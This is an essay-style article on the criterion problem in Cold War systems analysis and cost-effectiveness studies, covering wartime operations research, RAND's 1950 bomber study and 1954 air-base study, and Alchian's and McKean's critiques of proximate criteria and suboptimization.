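# The criterion problem in Cold War systems analysis and cost-effectiveness studies

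## What systems analysis was and what a criterion does in it

The criterion problem is the difficulty of choosing the rule by which a study ranks the options it compares. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that advised the United States Air Force, named the problem in the early 1950s. They were comparing bombers, bases and air defenses that the country would not use for years, and they found that analysts could use good data and correct arithmetic and still recommend the wrong option, because they ranked the options by a quantity that was not what the government most wanted. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, compared using a bad criterion to answering the wrong question. Charles Hitch headed RAND's economics division at the time, and in 1961 he took its methods to the Pentagon.

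### From operations research to systems analysis

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the scientific study of how to use existing forces and equipment, which Britain and the United States developed during the Second World War. The American antisubmarine group was typical. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency for military science, formed and funded it at the Navy's request, and its members evaluated new equipment, studied reports of actions at sea and analyzed tactical problems (Thorndike 1946, *Report No. 51*).

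Several of the best-known wartime results came from a change in what people counted. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes the antiaircraft guns that Britain put on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Guns were scarce, and for nearly a year officials argued over whether the program was worth its cost. Analysts then compared ships that had fired their guns with ships that had not, and found that gunfire spoiled the pilots' aim enough to cut a ship's chance of sinking by more than half. The guns were meant to protect ships, so the number of aircraft shot down was the wrong measure of their value.

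The choice of criterion also mattered in judging convoy size. In 1941 and 1942 a pack of German submarines sank about as many ships from a large North Atlantic convoy as from a small one, so large convoys looked no better when judged by losses per attack. But they were plainly safer when judged by the share of all crossing ships that were lost, and the authorities made convoys larger.

In such cases the war soon showed whether the analysts were right. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, stresses how much RAND lost without that check. The Air Force would have to live with RAND's recommendations for ten or fifteen years, and no current battle could test them. Quade and Boucher (1968) trace the name "systems analysis" to these first postwar studies, which compared weapon systems for development. Their book, *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, was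 RAND's guide for officials who had to use such work. Around 1950 RAND also took up national policy and strategy. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon received the idea coolly because they regarded strategy as an art.

Hitch saw no sharp line between systems analysis and the earlier work. He valued systems analysis for its wider view, which he illustrated with a RAND study of air defense. The Air Force armed certain interceptors well enough to give each a 50 per cent chance of killing a bomber it met. That was excellent by the standards of the last war, but the next war might open with one massive atomic strike. Nearly all the expense of an interceptor went into getting it to the point where it could fire. Extra armament added almost nothing to the total and could raise the kill probability by nearly half, for a loss of about 5 per cent in the aircraft's performance, so saving on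 armament made no sense. Hitch admitted that some officers had worked this out without a study, but the doctrine changed only after RAND presented one.

A cost-effectiveness study is narrower than a systems analysis. It compares options by what they cost and what they achieve, which have no common unit, and someone else has usually set the objective. Quade and Boucher explain the difference with the example of a household. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can estimate what each model will cost over five years and compare that with its capacity. If he has decided only to raise his family's standard of living, he may have to choose between a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and the hard part is finding out what the family wants.

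### The five elements

Hitch identified five elements in every study of this kind. The first is an objective, and the second is a set of alternative ways, or "systems", of reaching it. The third is the cost of each alternative, meaning the resources it takes. The fourth is a model, a set of equations or some other logical framework that connects the alternatives and their surroundings with results and costs. The fifth is the criterion, which relates objectives to costs and so ranks the alternatives.

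A small wartime case from Morse and Kimball contains all five. Early in the submarine war, merchant ships began to carry nets, swung out on booms, to stop torpedoes. The objective was to get ships and cargoes across the Atlantic. The alternatives were to go on fitting nets or to stop. The costs were the price of nets for 590 ships, their upkeep, and the fuel and time wasted because the nets slowed the ships. For a model, the analysts took ten ships that had been using their nets when torpedoes struck, and estimated that more than seven of them would have sunk without nets. By this reckoning the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships with their cargoes.

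That last figure is a measure of effectiveness, the quantity by which analysts judge how far an option achieves the objective. It does not yet say what to do. For that the analysts needed a criterion, and theirs was that the ships and cargoes saved should be worth more than the nets had cost. The nets had cost about twice as much, so the analysts advised against fitting any more. Had their criterion been to save the most ships whatever the expense, the same objective, the same measure and the same ten ships would have led them to put nets on every vessel in the fleet. (Morse and Kimball themselves often write "criterion" for what is here a measure of effectiveness, as they do in the convoy case.)

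Ten ships is a small sample. The calculation was at least possible because nets, ships and cargoes all had prices, although Morse and Kimball give no figure for the sailors.

### Opportunity cost and incommensurability

Money is often a poor measure of what a military choice costs. Quade and Boucher say the true cost of an option is the opportunities it rules out. Economists call this opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources.

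Morse and Kimball worked out something close to this for British aircraft in the last six months of 1942, measuring effort in hundreds of flights, or sorties, and gain in ships saved. A hundred sorties over convoys under threat of attack saved about 30 ships. Only about a tenth of convoys were under threat at any time, so a hundred sorties of routine escort, spread over all convoys, saved about 3. A hundred patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which German submarines crossed on their way to and from the Atlantic, sank half a submarine and delayed others, which together saved between 4 and 5 ships. Bombing the submarines' bases saved the fewest, roughly one ship per hundred sorties. About 1,100 sorties did enough damage to prevent 15 months of submarine patrol, and each submarine was sinking about 0.8 ship a month, so the bombing saved 12 ships in all.

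A commander who sent patrol aircraft to bomb the bases would therefore save one ship and give up the chance to save four or five. What the commander gives up depends on the aircraft, however. Morse and Kimball point out that heavy bombers could take time from other missions to hit the bases but could not escort convoys or patrol the Bay. Diverting the bombers would mean giving up some of those other missions, perhaps raids on German cities, and ships saved would not measure that loss.

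Two quantities are incommensurable when they have no agreed common unit. Analysts can sometimes find one. The British Admiralty wanted to know which weapons did the most harm to its cruisers, so it had to compare damaged ships with sunk ones. It measured the months each ship was out of service and counted a sunk cruiser as 36 months, about the time needed to build another. Bombs had caused more than half of the casualties, but on this scale a torpedo casualty was about three times as serious as one caused by a bomb. Morse and Kimball warn that it can be almost impossible to find a workable unit that does not prejudge the answer to some extent.

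Other quantities have no accepted conversion to a common unit. Quade and Boucher say that analysts of a campaign against guerrillas must count civilian injuries and deaths as a cost, because they may bring the guerrillas new recruits. An analyst might estimate the number of recruits, but there is no accepted rate for converting civilian deaths into guerrillas killed or dollars spent. Hitch listed targets destroyed and the probability of deterring a war as gains, and crews, aircraft and budget dollars as costs. A business can more or less convert everything into money and choose the largest surplus, but he wrote that for an air force things often "just won't add".

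### The bomber formation

Wartime analysts could often avoid this difficulty, as Hitch's standard example shows. The question was which formation bombers should fly to attack targets deep in Germany. Nearly everything else was fixed, including the type of aircraft (B-17s), their number, the targets, the bombs and the German defenses. Analysts didn't have to decide how many targets a lost bomber was worth, because they could hold losses constant and look for the formation that destroyed the most, or hold destruction constant and look for the formation that lost the fewest aircraft. Hitch observed that these rules are logically equivalent and give the same answer "for the same scale of attack".

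Suppose, using invented figures, that bombers in a tight formation destroy 40 targets for 10 aircraft lost, while bombers in a loose formation destroy 30 for the same losses. The tight formation is better if losses are fixed at 10. It is also better if destruction is fixed at 40 targets, because heavier attacks destroy more and lose more, so the loose formation would have to lose more than 10 aircraft to reach 40. More generally, let D(L) be the destruction a formation achieves for losses L. If D rises with L for both formations, and D(10) is greater for the tight one, then the loose one must lose more than 10 aircraft to achieve the same destruction.

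Hitch's proviso about scale matters because the choice of formation can depend on the size of the attack. Suppose that in much larger attacks the order reverses, and at 50 losses the tight formation destroys 90 targets and the loose one 120. An analyst who fixes losses at 10 will recommend the tight formation, and an analyst who fixes destruction at 120 targets will recommend the loose one. Both have calculated correctly, but they have assumed attacks of different sizes, and that size is for the commander to decide.

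The method also requires a single kind of gain and a single kind of loss. Suppose two bomber forces would destroy the same targets, one spending $2 billion and losing 600 airmen, the other spending $5 billion and losing 200. Holding the destruction fixed doesn't settle whether saving 400 airmen is worth another $3 billion. The analyst can also set a limit on deaths and look for the cheapest force within it, but then whoever chose the limit has decided how to trade money against lives.

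### The same choice ten years ahead

Analysts planning a future bomber have to treat as variables most of the things that wartime analysts could take as given. Hitch simplified the problem as far as he could and still had ten variables: the aircraft's speed, range and altitude, its formation and flight path, the number and location of its bases, the targets, the bombs and the enemy's defenses. If each can take only two values, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to compare. With four values each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576. The wartime formation problem, simplified to the same degree, had at most sixteen combinations.

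Faster computers were of limited help because someone still had to find data for every case. Analysts had to decide, mostly by judgment, which variables to keep, drop or combine. Hitch thought that most faulty systems analyses probably went wrong at this step. But in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, he agreed with Koopman that the most common fallacies in operations research in general lay in the choice of criteria. A poor choice of variables can be hard to tell apart from a poor choice of criteria, since an analyst who drops a variable has also decided that it will not count in the ranking.

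*The Relevance of Costs in Operations Research* argues that the role of cost also depends on the scope of the study and the time available for adjustment. An analyst who maximizes one objective under fixed constraints can largely ignore costs, as in the formation problem. When several objectives compete for a fixed supply, as they did for the British patrol aircraft, he needs to know how much each use takes away from the others. When planners can change the form and amount of what they buy, he has to use money to approximate real costs.

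A simple criterion such as "fewest losses for given destruction" presupposes that someone has settled what to destroy, in which war and in which year, and more computing could not settle that. Hitch's extreme case was the composition of the whole Air Force from 1956 to 1966. The best force for a thermonuclear war is not the best for small wars on the periphery, and heavy spending on missiles might suit 1966 but leave the country weak in 1960. RAND often retreated to smaller questions with their own criteria, a practice called suboptimization. This left open whether meeting the smaller criterion served the larger purpose. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) saw no essential difference between means and ends. For example, destroying a target is an end for the bomber crew but a means for the government.

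Uncertainty makes it harder to choose a criterion. If a plan rests on ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent. A bomber force that relies on overseas bases may be the best available if allies grant the bases and very bad if they refuse. To rank it against a costlier force that can fly from home, an analyst has to decide how much risk the country should run, and Hitch knew of no satisfactory general rule for deciding that. A planner who maximizes the average result may choose recklessly, and one who guards only against the worst case will miss chances to exploit the enemy's mistakes.

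Hitch did not think any of this counted against analysis. He argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Council and Congress had the same trouble with criteria, because nobody could give them a clear working statement of national objectives. Where decision-makers differed in their values, the analyst could only report which system suited which aim. This is a good reply to anyone who would go back to unaided judgment, but it does not show that analysts chose their criteria with care. Hitch (1953) had already complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that in practice they apparently took "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". By 1955 RAND had worked on the problem for eight years, and Hitch reported that it had found several criteria to avoid but few that were generally helpful.

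## Two RAND studies: bombers in 1950 and air bases in 1954

RAND's founders had hoped to find a general criterion. In January 1946 Warren Weaver, who had run the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war, wrote a classified essay on a general theory of air warfare. He wanted to measure "military worth", a quantity that would let planners compare any weapon or tactic with any other. According to Watts, Weaver thought of military worth as something like a firm's profit, the largest excess of return over cost. RAND tried to hire Weaver as its director. He declined, and RAND hired his wartime colleague John Williams to head a section called Evaluation of Military Worth.

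The philosopher Abraham Kaplan objected in a May 1948 RAND paper, *The Concept of Military Worth*. He called the problem "one of staggering complexity" and argued that military technology alone could not settle it. Decisions based on military worth had to account for the whole social process around a military action and all its purposes. Destroying a steel mill, for example, may be worth a great deal in a long war but very little in one that ends before the steel would have become tanks. It may even be a loss to a victor who has to rebuild the country.

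A RAND team under James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, had already taken an approach like Kaplan's. The Air Force had asked how to defend the United States against air attack and what defense the country could afford. Lipp's group answered in February 1948 with a ten-page paper, RM-28. Half of it set out assumptions, most of them political. The group assumed that a central purpose of American policy was to prevent a major war, that only the Soviet Union and its satellites could mount an atomic attack, and that American law and tradition ruled out an unprovoked first strike. The Soviet side would therefore almost certainly strike first. Since one bomb could destroy a city, even a very good defense would be inadequate. If 100 bombers attacked and the defenses stopped 90, the other ten could still destroy ten cities.

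Lipp's group recommended no defense system. They thought that spending on first-class intelligence would protect the country better than spending the same money on any defense they could conceive of, and that the country would have to rely mainly on its own bombers to discourage an attack. Watts admires the paper for putting the political setting first. Lipp's group described the problem well by looking at the whole purpose, but they ranked no options, so the paper gave little help to an Air Force that had to decide what to buy. The government went ahead with air defense anyway, and by mid-1957 it had 58 battalions of Nike antiaircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors.

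### Paxson's bombing study

In 1947 Edwin Paxson, another veteran of Weaver's panel, took charge of RAND's bomber study, the *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis*, or R-173. He set out to put every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations. The work kept growing, and the team expected that just finding the best aircraft would take well over a hundred equations linking size, shape, weight, engines and performance. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade also used game theory, the mathematics of choices made by opponents, to analyze duels between bombers and interceptors. For one position of the two aircraft, their model gave the interceptor a 60 per cent chance of destroying the bomber, but in the Second World War interceptors in roughly that position had succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

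This thirtyfold gap was an error in a model. If a model overstates the losses of every type of aircraft by a factor of thirty, the damage done per aircraft lost falls by the same factor for all of them, and their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if the error is larger for some types than for others, for instance because the model understates the protection that speed gives.

By the middle of 1949 RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, wanted a result, and the Air Force expected one in January 1950. Paxson narrowed the question. He supposed that the country had a fixed amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for its bombs, and a fixed sum of money to buy, operate and maintain a bomber force for four years. He then asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike. The fissile material limited the number of bombs, and the money limited the number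 of aircraft. The final study, dated March 1950, covered some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. Paxson's team judged them by three ratios:

- damage per dollar, at a fixed total cost and without regard to losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

A turboprop, an aircraft whose gas turbines drive propellers, with a starting weight of about 107,000 pounds was the best choice by both damage per dollar and damage per pound of aircraft lost. It would be cheap, have a good range without refueling, and perform just well enough to bomb the main Soviet industries. The best choice by damage per aircrew lost was a turboprop of about 170,000 pounds, presumably because a larger aircraft can do more damage for each crew it risks. The recommended bomber was therefore nearly 60 per cent heavier when the team counted losses in crews instead of pounds of aircraft, and the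 team could not settle by calculation which loss mattered more.

All three ratios favored turboprops over jets, but they rested on the same assumptions, so their agreement was not strong support. Several of these assumptions worked as hidden criteria, because they gave no value to qualities in which jets might have been better.

One assumption was that the war consisted of a single strike. In an invented example, the same money buys 30 turboprops or 20 jets, each carrying one bomb. After dropping their bombs, 40 per cent of the turboprops and 90 per cent of the jets get home from each mission. In one strike the turboprops deliver 30 bombs and the jets 20. In three strikes the turboprops deliver about 47 (30, then 12, then 5) and the jets about 54 (20, then 18, then 16). The criterion is bombs delivered per dollar in both cases, but the ranking reverses because the single-strike calculation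 gives no value to a bomber's later missions.

The required range also affected the choice of bomber. In RAND's later study of air bases, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) pointed out that the best jets of the time had a maximum combat radius (the distance an aircraft can fly to a target and still return) of between 3,000 and 4,000 nautical miles. Near that limit, every small increase in radius adds greatly to the cost of a jet but much less to the cost of a turboprop. An analyst who requires a long radius without refueling has therefore largely chosen the turboprop before ranking the alternatives.

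Paxson's team also assumed that the United States would still have only fission bombs in 1960, and that its bombers would make one all-out attack on Soviet industry. They did not consider a limited strike meant to persuade Moscow to halt an invasion of Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Either might have required a different aircraft.

### The critics and the B-52

In June 1950 General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's center for officer education, wrote to the chief of staff, dismayed by the recommendation. He had his staff prepare a detailed critique, which focused on the study's assumptions. They argued that the turboprop won largely because Paxson had assumed small budgets, and that jets would be the more efficient choice with more money. They also objected that he had ignored the "salvage" value of bombers that survived the first strike and could fly again.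 They thought a more realistic study with several strikes would probably favor the jet.

In March 1950 a small budget was a reasonable assumption. President Truman's fiscal 1950 budget limited defense to $14.3 billion, and some of the senior officers who planned Air Force purchases sympathized with R-173 because it accounted for such limits. After North Korea invaded the South, the Defense Department's budget authority passed $47 billion for fiscal 1951 and $60 billion for fiscal 1952. The assumption about bombs went out of date almost as fast. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bomber force, had a production hydrogen bomb in 1955.

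Paxson was in effect asking the Air Force to reverse course, so it was not a neutral judge of the dispute. It had settled with Boeing on an all-jet design for the B-52 in October 1948 and ordered 87 B-47s, medium-range jet bombers, a month later.

Watts thinks that the B-52's long life does much to vindicate the officers who rejected R-173. The aircraft entered service in 1955. Boeing built 102 of the last series in 1961 and 1962, and 76 of them were still in the active inventory when Watts wrote. The Air Force expected to keep them until at least 2040. This is weaker evidence about the 1950 dispute than it looks, because nobody built Paxson's turboprop and so there is no record to compare with the B-52's. Long service is also not unique to jets. The Soviet Union's Tu-95, a much larger turboprop than Paxson's, entered service at about the same time, and Russia was still flying it in the 2020s.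 And much of the B-52's later value came from conventional bombing with precision weapons, which neither side was arguing about in 1950.

The critics still had the better case, and they could make it before anyone had flown a B-52. Paxson had found the best bomber for one strike, at one budget, with one class of bomb, but the Air Force was choosing aircraft for a decade or more, during which all of these might change. The B-52's record shows how valuable an adaptable aircraft can be, and Paxson's ratios did not account for adaptability.

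RAND's own economists attacked the ratios in January 1951, and in 1952 its management gave up the search for a mathematical science of war. The Air Force rejected the turboprop bombers but welcomed systems analysis. Many airmen saw that its apparent scientific rigor would help them compete with the Navy for money.

### From building bases to keeping the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to study where it should put its overseas bases. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air-base construction in fiscal 1952, including $1.5 billion overseas. The request seemed to be about terrain, climate and building costs, and Albert Wohlstetter, then a RAND consultant, found it so tedious that he nearly declined. On reflection he saw that overseas bases would become more vulnerable as the Soviet Union built up its forces. That changed the question from where to build to how the bomber force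 could survive an attack and still do its job.

Judging bases by their construction cost could seriously mislead planners. Air Force rules required buildings and parked aircraft to be close together to save money, but this layout also made a base an excellent target for an atomic bomb. Wohlstetter and colleagues argued that the bombers lost in an attack, or the defenses needed to prevent their loss, would cost more than the crowded layout saved. They concluded that planners should choose bases by their effect on the cost and destructive power of the whole bomber force.

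For 1956 that force was to include about 1,600 B-47s and their reconnaissance versions, with a combat radius of only 1,750 nautical miles. The main industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases by routes that avoided the worst of the Soviet defenses. The Air Force had planned to keep most of the B-47s at home in peacetime and move nearly all of them overseas when war began. The team compared an improved version of this plan with three alternatives. All four systems used the same bombers and home bases, and in each case the Soviet side attacked the bases while the bombers attacked Soviet industry.

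| Base system in wartime | Main extra expenses | Cost of destroying the Soviet industrial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Supply, base defenses and bombers destroyed on the ground | Between the two US-based systems against 30 Soviet bombs; as high as air refueling against 120 |
| Intermediate overseas bases, farther from the Soviet border | Tankers, as well as supply, defenses and bombers destroyed on the ground | Worst of the four |
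| US bases with refueling in the air | Tankers | Far higher than with ground refueling |
| US bases with refueling on the ground overseas | Refueling bases and their defenses | Lowest |

Four distances explained most of the differences: those from the base to the target, to the best places for entering Soviet air defenses, to the base's source of supply, and to the points from which the enemy could attack the base. Bases closer to their targets could reach them more easily but were also more exposed to Soviet attack, so the team had to find out how much each distance cost.

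Air refueling was an expensive way to extend a bomber's radius. A B-47 system cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefueled radius of 1,750, five times as much at 4,200, and ten times as much at 5,200. A ground refueling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, leaving aside the base's defenses and likely damage. When the team considered only the effects of distance to the target, a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling.

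Bases close to the enemy were also more vulnerable to attack. About five-sixths of the planned overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, and most would have too little warning to get their aircraft into the air. Moving the bases partway back hardly helped, because a single atomic bomb could still destroy most of what was on a base. The danger fell sharply only well inside the American radar network, where crews could take off before the bombs arrived. Even there, an attack with 120 bombs might destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if the warning was inadequate, though with enough warning the loss could be less than 20 per cent.

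An ordinary base both housed bombers and refueled them. Under ground refueling overseas, bombers would be housed at home and stop abroad only for fuel, at irregular times and for two or three hours, at bases near enemy territory. An enemy who bombed a refueling base would probably find no bombers there. This protection also held up better than others as Soviet forces grew. If the Air Force spread its bombers over more bases, the Soviet Union could build more bombs, and if it spread them out within each base, the Soviet Union could build bigger ones. Neither response would do much against bombers that were not at the base. The Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers in much this way.

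The effect of changing the criterion is clearest in the team's figures for overseas bases with better defenses. Radar, interceptors, shelters and wider spacing raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. For the same money, the Air Force would have about 23 per cent fewer bombers before an attack and about 54 per cent more after it. A planner would therefore have chosen the defenses only if the criterion was surviving bombers rather than bombers bought.

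The Air Force received 92 briefings during the study, which incorporated its officers' responses. After its own staff reviewed the study, the Air Force adopted the main recommendation. Watts repeats an estimate by Quade that the study saved $1 billion in planned overseas construction and also made the force safer, though no war ever tested the plan. Quade worked at RAND and had advised Wohlstetter's team on method, so this is RAND's estimate of its own success. Wohlstetter and colleagues also acknowledged that the Air Force was already moving toward the preferred system by 1954, so some of the saving might have come without the study.

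### Why the second criterion worked better

Paxson looked for the most damage at a fixed cost, while Wohlstetter and colleagues looked for the lowest cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets, usually 100 aiming points, within two months. Both criteria compare damage with money, and neither measures military worth in Kaplan's sense. The base study did better because of what the team counted as costs, what they assumed the enemy could do, and how thoroughly they tested their results.

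Watts reports a different account of the criterion from Andrew Marshall, who worked at RAND in those years and recalled in 2016 that the survival of SAC's bombers had become Wohlstetter's main test. Survival was central to the study, but it was not the final criterion in the 1954 report. Wohlstetter (1958) explained why it could not be in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, which imagined a force of bombers taken apart and buried under concrete in the Antarctic. A Soviet attack could not destroy them, so they would score perfectly on survival, but they would pose no danger to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter treated the number of surviving bombers as an intermediate criterion, useful for weeding out poor systems early, but the final ranking had to account for the job those bombers were meant to do.

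The team also reversed the criterion, fixing the budget and counting the targets destroyed. As with Hitch's bomber formations, the two versions need not agree if they imply campaigns of different sizes. Here both favored ground refueling, and its lead grew drastically under the fixed budget. Bombers destroy more than their share of targets when more arrive than the defenses can handle. The budget bought more bombers under ground refueling because the other systems required more spending on tankers, supply and base defenses.

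Wohlstetter's team also let the Soviet side shift its fighters to meet each American system and attack the bases with different numbers of bombs. They asked what would happen if the Air Force prepared for one level of attack and met a heavier one. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers Soviet defenses would shoot down, so the team looked only for differences between systems large enough to hold despite such disagreements. They admitted they were much less confident where no system was clearly best.

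Luck did play a part. Wohlstetter's question was also smaller than Paxson's, because the Air Force had already chosen its bombers for the rest of the decade and his team only had to decide how to base them. Every system used the same aircraft, so many of the team's errors about aircraft performance or Soviet defenses would affect all the options alike. Paxson was choosing the aircraft itself, so similar errors could favor some options over others.

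Despite all these tests, the study measured the wrong thing in one important respect. The main purpose of the bomber force was to deter the Soviet Union from attacking at all, and a low cost of destroying factories is only indirect evidence that a force would do so. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the best force for deterring a war need not be the best for winning one. They also listed jobs to which their criterion gave no weight, such as slowing a Soviet advance into Western Europe, for which overseas bases had advantages.

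Wohlstetter admitted in 1958 that analysts acknowledged deterrence in their prefaces but seldom came back to it. He gave a hypothetical example. If the United States strikes first, a force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet bombers and a force based at home destroys only one-quarter. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the overseas force loses three-quarters of its strength and can do little in return, while the home force does nearly as much damage as before. The home force is therefore the better deterrent, even though the overseas force is better for starting a war. The 1954 criterion came closer to measuring deterrence than Paxson's because it counted bombers lost to a Soviet attack. But it still favored the force that could destroy Soviet industry at the lowest cost, and a force certain to do half that damage might have deterred the Soviet Union just as well.

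### Bases and politics

Hitch held in 1955 that the choice between home and overseas bases could not be separated from politics. The base study, which had made a firm recommendation on this choice the year before, is consistent with his view, because Wohlstetter's team made political judgments throughout, most of them openly.

Some of these concerned what allies would accept. Wohlstetter and colleagues reported that negotiations for base rights usually took two or three years, and that most agreements limited the number of American troops. Host countries worried about inflation, friction with well-paid foreigners and becoming targets themselves. Refueling bases needed few people, so they would be easier to obtain and keep. The planned bases were spread over some two dozen countries and territories, from Iceland to Ceylon. The team thought the United States would probably lose some of them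 but was much less likely to lose most. As insurance, they wanted some bombers that crews could convert into tankers.

Hitch had raised the difficulty of weighing a system that is excellent if allies cooperate and very bad if they refuse. Wohlstetter agreed that no formula could do it. He joked that an analyst can write down a criterion that multiplies each outcome by the probability that England, Libya, Canada or Texas will defect, but that nobody knows those probabilities. He proposed looking for a system that is good enough in enough situations for a rough judgment to settle the choice. Ground refueling met that test if one believed that losing every ally was improbable, but someone who thought it likely would have had good reason to buy more tankers.

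The team's cost accounting also rested on a political judgment. They charged overseas bases with the costs they could trace directly to them, including fighters, antiaircraft units and some foreign aid, but left out most aid and most American forces abroad. They argued that the United States would keep the sea lanes open and help to defend its allies wherever it put its bombers, and that no major political figure wanted to limit the country to defending its own hemisphere. A government that did want to defend only its own hemisphere would have needed some of those forces solely to protect its bases, and should have included their cost. In the figures that considered only distance, these added costs would have had to more than triple the cost of the ground-refueled campaign before air refueling became cheaper. That is a wide margin, but it was not impossible for the added costs to exceed it,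 since the country's defense budget had passed $60 billion in a single year.

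## Why the real objective could not be computed: RAND's economists, 1951–1958

RAND's economists attacked Paxson's ratios in an internal paper of January 1951, *What Is the Best System?* (D-860), by Armen Alchian and five colleagues. Watts knows of no earlier formulation of the criterion problem. RAND's official purpose was to recommend the preferred weapons and techniques of intercontinental air war, and its specialists could estimate what each bomber would cost and how much damage it would do. Alchian and his colleagues pointed out that these estimates, however good, could not show which bomber was better without a valid criterion. They thought some of the criteria then in use would pick out a good system only by accident.

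In principle, the right criterion was what Alchian and colleagues called a Social Utility function. This rule would give every outcome a single number for its value to the country, taking account of targets destroyed, airmen killed, money and fuel used, and everything else that matters. The best system would be the one with the highest number. Alchian and colleagues stated that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one. Watts thinks this is still true. He compares deriving one to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, though he concedes that nobody is likely to prove it impossible by strict logic.

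They proposed to work with two smaller functions instead, U = O(a) − C(b), where *a* stands for the things the country wants more of, such as Soviet targets destroyed, and *b* for the things it gives up, such as dollars. If utility divides this way, an analyst can give every system the same budget, so that C is the same for all of them, and rank them by O alone without deciding how many dollars a target is worth. The results are incomplete but, as far as they go, consistent with the unknown function U.

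The division assumes that destroying one more target is worth the same whatever the country has given up to destroy it. But if the bombers took so much of the budget that the United States had no army left in Europe, destroying Soviet rail yards would be worth less, because there would be nobody to fight the troops left short of supplies.

Even with the division in place, someone has to decide what goes into O. Alchian and colleagues thought this unavoidably required judgment, because the political goals for which a country fights are usually categorical and cannot be measured in amounts. In another example with invented figures, two forces cost the same. Force A would destroy 60 factories and 10 airfields, and force B would destroy 30 of each. If an airfield counts the same as a factory, A wins by 70 to 60. If an airfield counts double, B wins by 90 to 80. The ranking reverses once an airfield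 counts for more than one and a half factories, so analysts who agree on every fact about the two forces can still disagree about which to buy.

The cost function is also hard to compute, though it looks easier because it comes in dollars. Alchian and colleagues treated a dollar in the defense budget as a general claim on the country's resources, including labor and stocks of petroleum and uranium. The true cost of a bombing system was the opportunity cost of those resources plus the lives lost. Budget figures omit the lives and usually omit the value of aircraft that survive.

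This gave the economists a more basic objection to Paxson's ratios than the Air University's complaint about his assumptions. A ratio such as damage per pound of aircraft lost compares one output with one input. Other inputs are scarce too, and a designer can improve the ratio by using more of them. Suppose one force costs $2 billion, loses a million pounds of aircraft and destroys 50 targets, while another costs $6 billion, loses half a million pounds and destroys 40. The expensive force has a much better ratio, at 80 targets per million pounds against 50. But $6 billion would buy three of the cheaper forces. Even if diminishing returns meant that the three destroyed only 120 targets instead of 150, they would still do three times as much damage as the expensive force.

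### Criteria as substitutes

Roland McKean, another RAND economist, explained the problem to a civilian audience in a lecture in April 1953. His *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) describes a criterion as a practical substitute for the function that the decision-maker would really like to maximize. Nobody can measure that function directly, so the decision-maker uses a measurable proximate criterion instead.

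He began with efficiency, which engineers tend to regard as a matter of fact. Because energy is conserved, all the energy that goes into a steam engine comes out in some form, so every engine is 100 per cent efficient unless someone decides that only some of the output is useful. An engine that is poor at turning fuel into work may also earn its owner more than any other.

McKean doubted that aiming at profit was much simpler for a business than aiming at utility. He imagined managers choosing among three policies. The first brings in more this year, the second brings in more next year, and the third has higher expected profits in every year but a greater risk of huge losses. An instruction to maximize profits does not settle the choice, which depends on how the managers feel about waiting and about risk. They have no formula for that, just as a government has none for the national interest.

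According to McKean, an analyst trying to find the best policy outright would have to consider every alternative and every way of dividing resources among them. He would also have to allow for every outside event that might affect the results, estimate how likely each was, and use the decision-maker's actual utility function. No study does any of these things, so in McKean's terms all optimization is incomplete.

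His main example was a maker of industrial machinery that has to deliver parts to its customers. The firm might compare railroads with its own trucks and never consider air freight. Adding the obvious substitutes does not solve the problem, because very different things compete for the same money. The firm may do better to buy an overhead crane than to improve its deliveries. Lipp's group at RAND had made such a comparison in 1948, between spending on intelligence and spending on air defense.

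Events outside the study can also reverse its conclusion. The firm might move its plant, or its West Coast sales might boom. Within months, the Korean War overturned Paxson's assumption of small budgets.

Finally, the firm cannot work out how each delivery system would affect its profits, so it settles for a more manageable criterion, such as the lowest cost of delivering within 48 hours. That leaves out whether the parts arrive undamaged and how the system affects other departments' costs. Adding requirements helps, but it is hard to know where to stop. McKean noted that an oil company looking for the cheapest way to store its products could specify their gum content after two months, or after six, as well as their sediment, color, ash and perhaps a dozen other properties.

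He concluded that nobody could show that incomplete optimization leads, in general, toward the desired objective, and that some of it might do worse than flipping coins. This logical point doesn't establish how often studies go wrong, but it rules out a common defense of a doubtful criterion, that an approximate answer must be better than none.

### Suboptimization and spillovers

Large organizations complicate the problem further because no one person makes all the decisions. Congress and the President divide money among departments, departments divide it among programs, and people lower down choose the trucks and typewriters. McKean defined suboptimization as choosing from a relatively narrow list of options at any administrative level below the highest. He thought this was unavoidable, and that the mistake was to do it with a criterion that worked against the organization's aims. A sales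 department might maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, or a government office the number of letters written per typist, without necessarily helping its employer. McKean used the word neutrally, but it has since come to mean the mistake of improving one part at the expense of the whole, as in Watkins's *Suboptimization*.

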